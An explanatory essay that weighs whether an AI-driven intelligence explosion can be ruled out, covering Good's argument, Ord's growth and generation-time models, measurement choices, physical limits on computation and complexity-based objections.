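# Can an AI-driven intelligence explosion be ruled out? Physical limits, the historical record and reasoning under uncertainty

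## What an intelligence explosion is and what ruling it out would take

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI so fast that years of earlier progress happen in months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that a series of ever better machines would follow. Many people think this can't happen, citing physical limits on computation, the supply of chips and electricity, or the history of technology, in which growth has usually levelled off. Whether any of them is right depends largely on which claim they are denying, because writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean several things.

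### Good's argument

Good (1965) made the argument in a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are set out below, including the fourth, which Good left unstated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
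4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design machines that are better still.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

In the full passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints, Good makes the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

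The first three steps are close to true by definition. Step 3 has a small gap, since a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers closed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by arguing that people built the first such machine, so its design is within human ability, and a better designer can improve on it unless people had already found the best possible design.

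The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5 and on the word "unquestionably". Good claimed that an explosion would certainly follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, not that anyone would build one. The premises don't establish this, because they cover only what the machine *could* do. For an explosion to happen, somebody also has to set the machine to work on its successor, the materials have to be available, and each round has to yield enough to make the next possible. The premises also set no timescale. If every new machine took thirty years to build, the chain would still satisfy steps 1 to 4, but nobody would call it an explosion.

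Chalmers gives a simple case in which the gains shrink. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on without end. Every machine is better than its maker, but the gains compound to only about 21 per cent in total. One coherent case like this is enough to show that an explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow, and the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned that word. The case doesn't show that an explosion can't happen. The outcome depends on how much each improvement increases a machine's ability to design the next one, which the definition of ultraintelligence doesn't specify.

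### The feedback loop, and where AI stands

People now use the term recursive self-improvement for Good's loop, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes loops whose gains soon die out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. He calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time.

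Three more terms come up often. Compute is the amount of computation available for training, running and testing AI systems. A bottleneck is an input, such as the result of a slow experiment, that limits the speed of the whole process because more thinking can't replace it. A ceiling is a maximum level of ability, set by physics, resources or the current design.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, distinguishes the system that does the tasks from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to that system. A system can get better at its tasks round after round while the improver stays the same, but Good's argument requires the improver to get better too.

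As of December 2026, AI already does some of this work. Ord mentions systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, though Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, judge that the automation of AI research has only just begun. Outside AI research, AI has done more than most older arguments allow for. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge guided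 the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also report that AI systems have translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Arguments that assume machines can't do original intellectual work of the highest difficulty are therefore out of date, although proving a theorem about prime numbers does not itself improve AI.

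### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion comes from the word "singularity", which many people use for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. The loose sense covers any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The sense he considers core is Good's loop, whether or not it reaches infinity. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses "singularity" for the end state, "explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism. To decide what can be ruled out, it is more useful to sort the claims by the kind of growth they predict.

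The boldest claim is that ability follows a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date, a mathematical singularity. In the classic scenario, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so the number of doublings grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches.

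A weaker claim is that growth will be super-exponential for a period, meaning that its percentage rate will keep rising, whether or not the curve ever reaches infinity. The claim that matters for most practical purposes is that years' worth of progress at the earlier pace will happen in months, whatever the shape of the curve.

An example adapted from Ord shows how these differ. Suppose human researchers double some measure of AI ability every year. Then AI takes over the research and makes the same discoveries in the same order, but ten times as fast. The measure now doubles about every five weeks and rises 1,024-fold in a year, which would have taken human researchers a decade. The growth rate jumps once and then stays constant, so growth is exponential and the measure never becomes infinite. A proof that no real quantity can become infinite therefore wouldn't rule out a decade of progress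 in a year. Nor would a ceiling on the measure, unless it were close to the starting level. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the measure would reach it after about two years, instead of the twenty that human researchers would need.

Growth can also be super-exponential without being fast. An economy that grew by 2 per cent one year, 2.1 per cent the next and 2.2 per cent the year after would be growing super-exponentially, but at that pace its growth rate would take eighty years to reach 10 per cent.

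Hardly anyone defends the infinite version. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field believes it, and he notes that even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book did much to popularise the word "singularity", found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The more careful modellers try to estimate how much progress would be compressed into a short period. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens after AI has taken over all the AI research at one company, with compute held fixed and a ceiling on how good software can get. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. They gave about a 40 per cent chance to three years of progress within four months, which is closer to what "explosion" suggests.

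These results depend heavily on the returns to research, meaning the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. This is a version of the quantity missing from Good's argument. The loop slows down if the number is below one, and speeds up if it is above one and nothing else holds the loop back. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either outcome. They call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and their percentages apply only if full automation arrives. But their model already includes a ceiling, so showing that infinite growth is impossible would not change the percentages.

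### What exactly grows

A system can become more intelligent, meaning it can solve problems that earlier systems couldn't solve at any price. It can become cheaper, so that many more copies can do the same work. Or it can gain power over the world outside the computer. An explosion in one of these respects need not mean an explosion in the others.

The simulation by Davidson and Houlden tracks how efficiently software turns compute into research work. Ord calls a runaway increase in this efficiency a labour explosion. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But falling costs alone could have large effects. Genewein and colleagues take a fourfold yearly fall in the compute cost of a fixed task as a conservative figure. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand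 dollars in ten years, even if the best systems never got any smarter. Yudkowsky describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the skilled work and the world economy doubles in a matter of months, even though nobody in it is cleverer than people are now.

So an argument that there is little room above the best human minds, if it worked, would count against greater intelligence but not against a billion cheap copies of those minds. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose results a computer can check, and Ord points out that even unlimited compute might leave a system weak wherever nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

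Power is a further step. Chalmers observes that the ability to wage war or make peace doesn't amplify itself, and explodes only to the extent that it goes along with an ability that does, such as programming. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They are surely right, but those limits don't rule out three years of AI progress in four months. AI research could go ten times as fast even if the weather stayed unpredictable more than a few weeks ahead.

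### What a denial has to show

Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion may mean that the case for it is unsupported, that it is improbable, that it is impossible in practice, or that physical law excludes it. These claims require very different evidence.

*Unsupported* is the most modest of these. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, objects that sixty years have passed without empirical validation, and that no AI architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. To establish that the claim is unsupported, a critic has to examine the arguments for an explosion and find a premise that lacks support. Even then the claim may be true, and it follows only that people should stop asserting it. The missing track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Good predicted what would happen once machines design machines better than people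 do. No machine did that across the board in those sixty years, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion. The record does count against anyone who thought runaway self-improvement was already under way by 2025.

Calling an explosion *improbable* states a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The claim needs a number, a date and a threshold for what counts as an explosion. The number needs support from either comparable past cases or a model with ranges that reflect the uncertainty in its inputs. Davidson and Houlden give ten years of progress within four months a chance of about 10 per cent, which is improbable but far too high to rule out. Non-technical obstacles also affect the probability. A war, a ban or a general unwillingness to build the technology might stop an explosion, and Chalmers thinks that motives of this kind, in people or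 in the machines, are the most likely obstacle. But an explosion is still possible if people could cause one and choose not to.

*Practically impossible* means that no arrangement people could realistically bring about would produce an explosion, even though no law of nature prevents one. To show this, a critic has to name a bottleneck, show that better thinking can't get round it, and show that it takes effect before AI has got even a few years ahead of the old pace. This has to hold for every route. The loops that Ord lists range from decades (inventing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's finest chips) through months (better methods for the main training run) to seconds (redesigning the software scaffold around a finished model). Slow chip-making blocks only the first of these. Ord expects the very fast loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, which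 helps the critic's case. Yudkowsky sketches what a successful case would look like, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only logarithmically more done than one. Anyone who could establish that for AI research in general would have shown most of what is needed to call an explosion practically impossible.

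Showing that an intelligence explosion is *impossible by physical law* requires deriving a limit and showing that it lies below what an explosion needs. A trend is not enough. The second step is the hard one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress correspond to about a thousandfold increase. A limit a million times above today's systems would leave room for six years of progress at that rate.

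A definition can hide the same gap. Yudkowsky discusses one from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, under which a program improves itself only if it raises its own Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of its shortest full description) while cut off from the outside world. In isolation, this quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But AI companies give their systems new data, test results and more chips. A program can also improve without needing a longer description, for example by doing the same work in half the time.

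## Infinite growth, accelerating growth and fast finite growth

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion rest on a single rule that relates how fast AI improves to how good it already is. Small changes in that rule determine whether AI capability levels off, climbs steadily or goes to infinity on a definite date. Ord works through these cases in a paper published in August 2026. The main result is that infinite growth is harder to get than the usual models suggest. But growth can be extremely fast while remaining finite, so this result supports scepticism about an intelligence explosion less than it seems to.

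### The rule behind the models

Under the standard rule, the level of ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. The effect of the power is easiest to see in how long each doubling takes.

Suppose A has just doubled. To double again, it must rise twice as far as it did last time. If the exponent is 1, A is also rising twice as fast, so the next doubling takes as long as the last one and growth is exponential. If the exponent is 0, the speed hasn't changed, so the next doubling takes twice as long and A rises in a straight line. If the exponent is one half, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

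With an exponent of 2, each time A doubles it improves four times as fast but has only twice as far to go to double again, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If A starts at 1 with an initial rate of improvement of 1 per year, the first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Any number of doublings fits within one year, so A passes every finite level before the year ends, which is a mathematical singularity. The roboticist Moravec (2003) solved this case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. Any exponent above 1 is enough, but the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. By Moravec's formula, it comes at year 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and at year 100 for 1.01.

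The exponent depends on how research works. Ord starts from a standard economic model in which extra researchers get in each other's way and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas prevents even exponential growth. But if AI does the research and A is the efficiency of its software, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The exponent is then 1, plus a measure of how well extra researchers add up, minus a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is above 1 when the first measure is larger than the second, which in this model is the same as returns to research above one.

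### Accelerating growth that never becomes infinite

The true rule may not be a power of A. For any other rule, we can test for a singularity by adding up the time each small gain takes as A rises without limit from its starting level. If f(A) is the rate of improvement at level A, this total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity if the total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The rate must also stay above zero throughout, or A would stall.

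In Ord's main example, A grows at a rate of A × log A, where log A is the natural logarithm of A. Because log A also keeps growing, the rate rises more than in proportion to A, so growth is super-exponential. Each doubling is faster than the last. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a year and the thousandth about a thousandth. But the doubling times shrink too slowly for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit. A is therefore always finite, though by year ten it has more than 6,600 digits.

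Moravec found that a small change to a rule of this kind, squaring the logarithm, brings the singularity back. Ord can imagine the unsquared version arising if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that this would require a narrow range of conditions, and that either of the two drags on research could easily prevent it.

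Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) had already drawn this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They separate a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They get the first by letting machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace, which makes the growth rate of output rise exponentially. They get the second by letting machines do all the work of producing ideas. So, at least for an economy, accelerating growth without a singularity doesn't need a finely tuned formula, because it can also happen when the technology that drives growth comes from outside the feedback loop.

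### What changes when improvement comes in steps

In the models so far, improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. But AI companies have to design, train and test a system before it can help build a successor, and that takes weeks or months.

If the improvement under the rule with exponent 2 arrives in steps, A grows by its own square at each step. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, and after ten steps it has 209 digits. A is still finite after any finite number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount.

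The two versions diverge within the first year. If each step takes a year, A is only 2 at the end of that year, when the continuous model has reached infinity. If the year is divided into ten steps, each adding a tenth of A², A reaches about 6.1. Shorter steps give higher values because gains start to compound sooner, but A would become infinite only if the number of steps were infinite.

This is why Ord puts so much weight on the generation time. If the loop takes the same time on every round, or never gets shorter than some minimum, there can be no singularity, however much each round adds. If the loop keeps getting shorter, there can be. His theorem states exactly when. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

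- The generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total.
- The gains, added together without end, exceed every finite total.

Both conditions are necessary. Infinitely many rounds are not enough if the gains level off below some limit, nor are unlimited gains if only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date.

Ord illustrates this with two counterintuitive examples. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity because its generation times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth generation time is 1/n^1.01, which shrinks only slightly faster, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. This loop does have a singularity, because its generation times have a finite sum while its gains add up to infinity.

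Whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Suppose the first round takes a year in each loop. Starting from A = 1, the loop without a singularity multiplies ability 2,048-fold in 22 months, and three months later A has 620 digits. The loop with a singularity takes about a hundred years to get that far, and after fifty years its gains total only about 69. Over the next decade, the loop without a singularity is therefore far more worrying.

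### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In the scenario associated with Ray Solomonoff, successive doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on. This meets both conditions, because the times add up to 4 years and the speed grows without limit.

Those round numbers are a later simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and every two years once an AI community of equal size joins them. The date of the singularity then depends on spending. If a year's budget, at the starting prices, buys AI equal to the whole human computer-science community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years, so cutting the spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold.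 Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he instead forecast at least hundredfold growth over about eleven years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modelled how knowledge grows once computers take over the research. If computer speed rises in proportion to accumulated knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, there is a singularity, meaning that knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. A similar threshold applies to the time each generation of machines takes. If the nth generation runs n times as fast as the first and takes 1/n as long, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of the original time, and the total is infinite. If the nth generation runs n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total is only about 1.64 times the length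 of the first.

To achieve infinite growth in a finite time, a physical process would have to go through infinitely many design cycles, each shorter than the last. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these cycles can become arbitrarily short, because each kind of cycle probably has some minimum length.

### Floors, ceilings and the four phases

If the loop can't get shorter than some minimum, Solomonoff's series eventually becomes a steep but steady exponential instead of reaching infinity at year four. For example, if no doubling can take less than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, the first five doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, but every later one takes a tenth of a year. Computers are then about 65,000 times as fast as at the start by year five, and they get another thousand times faster with each further year.

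A ceiling on ability itself would stop the growth altogether. Ord distinguishes six such ceilings. The highest is a limit on intelligence however many resources are available. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game in which the other side had a decisive advantage, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. The second highest is the most intelligence that a given stock of resources can support. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.

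Other limits depend on the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may lack knowledge that depends on context or that people can't easily put into words, which would leave an otherwise very capable system weak in some areas. Growth may also stall early because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

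These ceilings are not equally useful for ruling out an explosion. The limits of physics may be too far away to matter. Limits specific to silicon chips or neural networks may be much closer, but a new design could lift them.

A ceiling on growth may not show in the early data. In the usual equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling that A has reached. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, it slows growth at the start by only one part in a million. When A reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half.

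Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on ability and gets a sequence of four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. Human researchers produce exponential growth at today's sort of pace.
1. AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
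3. Ability approaches its ceiling and the curve levels off.

This assumes that each round improves ability by a constant percentage, which Ord considers quite plausible but doesn't claim to have shown. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

If we add a ceiling to the floor example at about a million times the starting speed and, for simplicity, ignore the slowdown just below it, reaching the ceiling takes twenty doublings. The five in phase 1 take almost four years and multiply speed 32-fold. The other fifteen, in phase 2, take eighteen months. So a critic has to do more than show that growth can accelerate only briefly, because most of the increase may come after the acceleration has ended.

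In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord himself called an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely, because he suspects that AI research needs breakthroughs that AI can't yet supply. He also doubted that the exact shape of the curve matters much if growth stops not far above its starting level, and noted that an exponential that doubles every week is very different from one that doubles every decade. The theory often gives little indication of where growth stops or how long each doubling takes.

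### How the choice of measure creates or hides a singularity

So far A has stood for "ability", but nobody knows how to put a number on ability. Even people who agreed on how to rank every AI system could disagree about which numbers to give the ranks.

Whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's skill, are essentially the logarithm of a more basic number called strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means they have improved roughly exponentially in strength. Similarly, if A grows at a rate of A × log A, its growth is super-exponential, but the logarithm of A grows exponentially and the logarithm of that logarithm grows linearly.

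A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But a change of scale can remove it when one measure has a limit and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system fails on 10 per cent of tasks, and the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year until it reaches zero in year five. On that scale progress is a straight line. But the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and in year five it is infinite. It becomes infinite only because the system is now perfectly reliable at those tasks.

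Ord compares this with a case from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had a singularity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remains whatever coordinates are used. A claim that some measure of AI is heading for infinity needs a similar check, to see whether the infinity comes from the choice of measure. Ord applies this check to the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity.

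A measure can also hide a singularity. For example, a chess program's strength might follow the exponent-2 rule and become infinite after one year. If the program is tested only against a fixed opponent that starts as its equal, it wins half its games at the start, two thirds after six months and 91 per cent after nine tenths of the year. The win rate rises smoothly to 100 per cent, with no sign that strength is going to infinity.

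This also weakens the simplest argument against a singularity, that nothing real can become infinite, because some measures can do so without breaking any physical law. But Ord doubts that measures like these could drive an explosion. They track how long a system can go without failing, and longer runs don't by themselves make the next generation arrive sooner.

### What growth data can settle

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove that if capability grows at a rate of at least a positive constant times capability raised to a power above 1, it reaches infinity by a date that can be calculated. If the power is 1 or less and the multiplier stays bounded, capability doesn't reach infinity in finite time. They suggest estimating the power from logged data on capability and resources, and using the result to certify safety or raise an alarm.

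The theorem is sound, but it requires the condition to hold at every level of ability above the starting point, and the logs cover only the levels that AI has already reached. Ord objects that a singularity depends on the whole curve. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the rule, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor exclude one. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the exponent is one half until A reaches a million, and 2 after that. Starting from 1, with time measured in years, A would take 1,998 years to reach a million, with every measurement indicating diminishing returns, and would then go to infinity in about half a minute.

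Data can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose A grows by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months. In the standard model, rising growth rates mean a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would never become infinite, though after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level. Measurement error adds to the problem, because measures of AI ability are rough and, near the border, a tiny difference in the exponent completely changes the long-run outcome.

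Ord still treats an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord also warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of infinite growth, because a tenfold speed-up without a singularity would already be dangerous. He expects that work on controlling AI, and society's ability to respond to it, would speed up less than AI's abilities. People would also lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power, because each release would be a much larger jump. And the gap between competitors would widen. A company that got its tenfold speed-up six months after the leader would be behind by what used to be five years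 of progress.

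## Limits set by physics and computational complexity

Physicists have calculated some of the limits that Ord lists, at least for computation. A computer has to use some energy to erase a bit, its mass limits how many operations it can carry out per second, and its signals can't travel faster than light. Computer scientists have a separate reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Many useful problems get so much harder as they grow that even a huge increase in computing power helps little. Some of the physical limits are closer than people tend to assume, but they restrict how capable AI can become, and we can learn little from them about how fast it gets there. The argument from complexity is about speed, so it would be a stronger objection if its premises held.

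### The energy cost of an operation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

For comparison, Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's minimum, that much energy would erase about 250 million bits. Each operation erases more than one bit, so the chip uses less than 250 million times the minimum energy. The exact multiple depends on how many bits an operation erases.

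| Assumption about one 16-bit operation | Bits erased | Gap between the H100 and Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two 16-bit numbers go in, one comes out, and nothing else is lost | 16 | about 15 million-fold |
| Every transistor in a simple 16-bit multiplier erases one bit | 4,800 | about 50,000-fold |

Both rows assume a temperature of 300 kelvin and a chip running at its full rated speed and power. The figure of 4,800 transistors is a rough estimate from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Newer chips are more efficient than the H100, but not by enough to change the orders of magnitude.

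CMOS, today's transistor technology, will stop becoming more energy-efficient well before it reaches Landauer's bound. Ho and colleagues estimated its limit by adding up the energy that chips cannot avoid using. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs perhaps 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum for each switch. The wires use even more energy. On current chips, sending one bit across the chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

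These margins look smaller when compared with the recent pace of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a 200-fold gain is equivalent to about two years and four months of progress, and the 50,000-fold gap to Landauer's bound is equivalent to less than five years. This gives some support to the sceptical view that gains in chip efficiency can't carry an explosion very far.

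But AI can improve even if chips don't become more efficient. Companies can build more chips and buy more electricity. Software can also get more out of each operation, and no law of thermodynamics limits how much. Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds compute fixed, so a limit on operations per joule doesn't affect its result.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. Such "reversible" computers are very hard to build. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate, along with analogue chips, optical connections and designs that merge memory with logic. Their 200-fold limit therefore applies to the current design, and a different design could exceed it.

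### Mass and distance

Landauer's bound concerns the energy a computer gives off as heat, while other bounds concern the energy it contains. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly distinct one, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time is. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used an argument of this kind to conclude that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, which is its mass times the speed of light squared, divided by Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd used a later theorem that gives a figure four times as high, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

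An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chip and its housing weigh about a kilogram, that is more than 35 orders of magnitude below the bound. The size of this gap means little in practice, because a computer could reach the bound only by using its whole mass as energy, and Lloyd calculated that its contents would then be at more than half a billion degrees. The bound rules out infinite speed but almost nothing else that anyone has proposed.

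The speed of light is a more practical constraint. At the H100's clock rate of 1.83 billion cycles a second, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, as Ho and colleagues point out, so the parts of a fast processor have to sit close together. A message between data centres on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, during which each chip goes through more than 120 million cycles. A very large machine therefore can't operate as a single tightly connected unit at the speed of its chips.

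It can still split its work among many copies that occasionally exchange results, as human researchers do. Signals also travel far more slowly in brains. The fastest nerve signals move at roughly 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human head, while light travels 450 kilometres in the same time.

### A ceiling is not a speed limit

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so an H100 draws as much power as about 35 brains. Nobody knows how many chip operations would match the brain's work, so their efficiency can't be compared directly. But the brain shows that physics allows human-level thinking at 20 watts. At that rate, a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would support 50 million such minds. Engineers may not be able to match this with transistors, but a physical argument against an explosion can't rest on the claim that today's machines, which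 use far more power, are near the physical limit of energy efficiency for human-level thinking.

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, argues from limits more cautiously in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway exponential growth would follow. He writes that physical laws limit any thinking machine, and that the complexity of intelligence may impose further limits. He grants that nothing suggests human intelligence is close to such a limit, but nothing shows that the limit is far above us either. The figures above answer part of the question, since they leave raw computation far from its physical limits, but nobody has a calculation like Landauer's for intelligence itself.

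Even an exact figure for the physical limit on chip efficiency would not show how quickly chips could reach it. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of AI chips. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement takes about 21 years. If AI did the same research and engineering ten times as fast, the improvement would take about two years. Only the faster case would resemble an explosion, although both end at the same efficiency under the same laws of physics.

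Physics sets a minimum generation time, because every round of improvement needs some operations and signals take time to cross the machine. That minimum is a tiny fraction of the weeks or months that companies now need. The speed of light also limits expansion into space to a volume that grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth in resources has to stop eventually. An explosion that lasts a year or two would end long before this limit mattered.

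Of all these ceilings, the 200-fold limit on transistors is the closest, but it covers only one of the routes to better AI.

### The argument from computational complexity

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some combination of their values. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. A machine that tests 10¹⁵ combinations a second would take about a second for 50 variables, 19 minutes for 60 and 40 million years for 100. A machine a million times as fast could handle only 20 more variables in the same time.

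Several writers have used this kind of growth against an intelligence explosion. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen spells out the steps that they usually leave implicit, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to the hard classes of problem.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than the others can.
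4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. So even a very capable AI, or many of them, would change little.

The technologist Ramez Naam applied the argument to self-improvement. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 per cent of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself and produce a mind at 100 per cent of its level with almost no work.

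Naam followed this up with a spreadsheet by one of his readers, in which almost every non-linear level of difficulty made growth level off. That result depends on the assumption that each machine designs its successor from scratch. Suppose a team of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2 in one round, and the difficulty is N². If every machine has to start from scratch in a round of the same length, the levels go 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, and never exceed 4. If each machine instead builds on its predecessor's work, it has to supply only the difference between its successor's N² and its own, and the levels go 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7 and so on, without limit. AI research is much more like the second case, because researchers keep what they have learned when they begin a new model.

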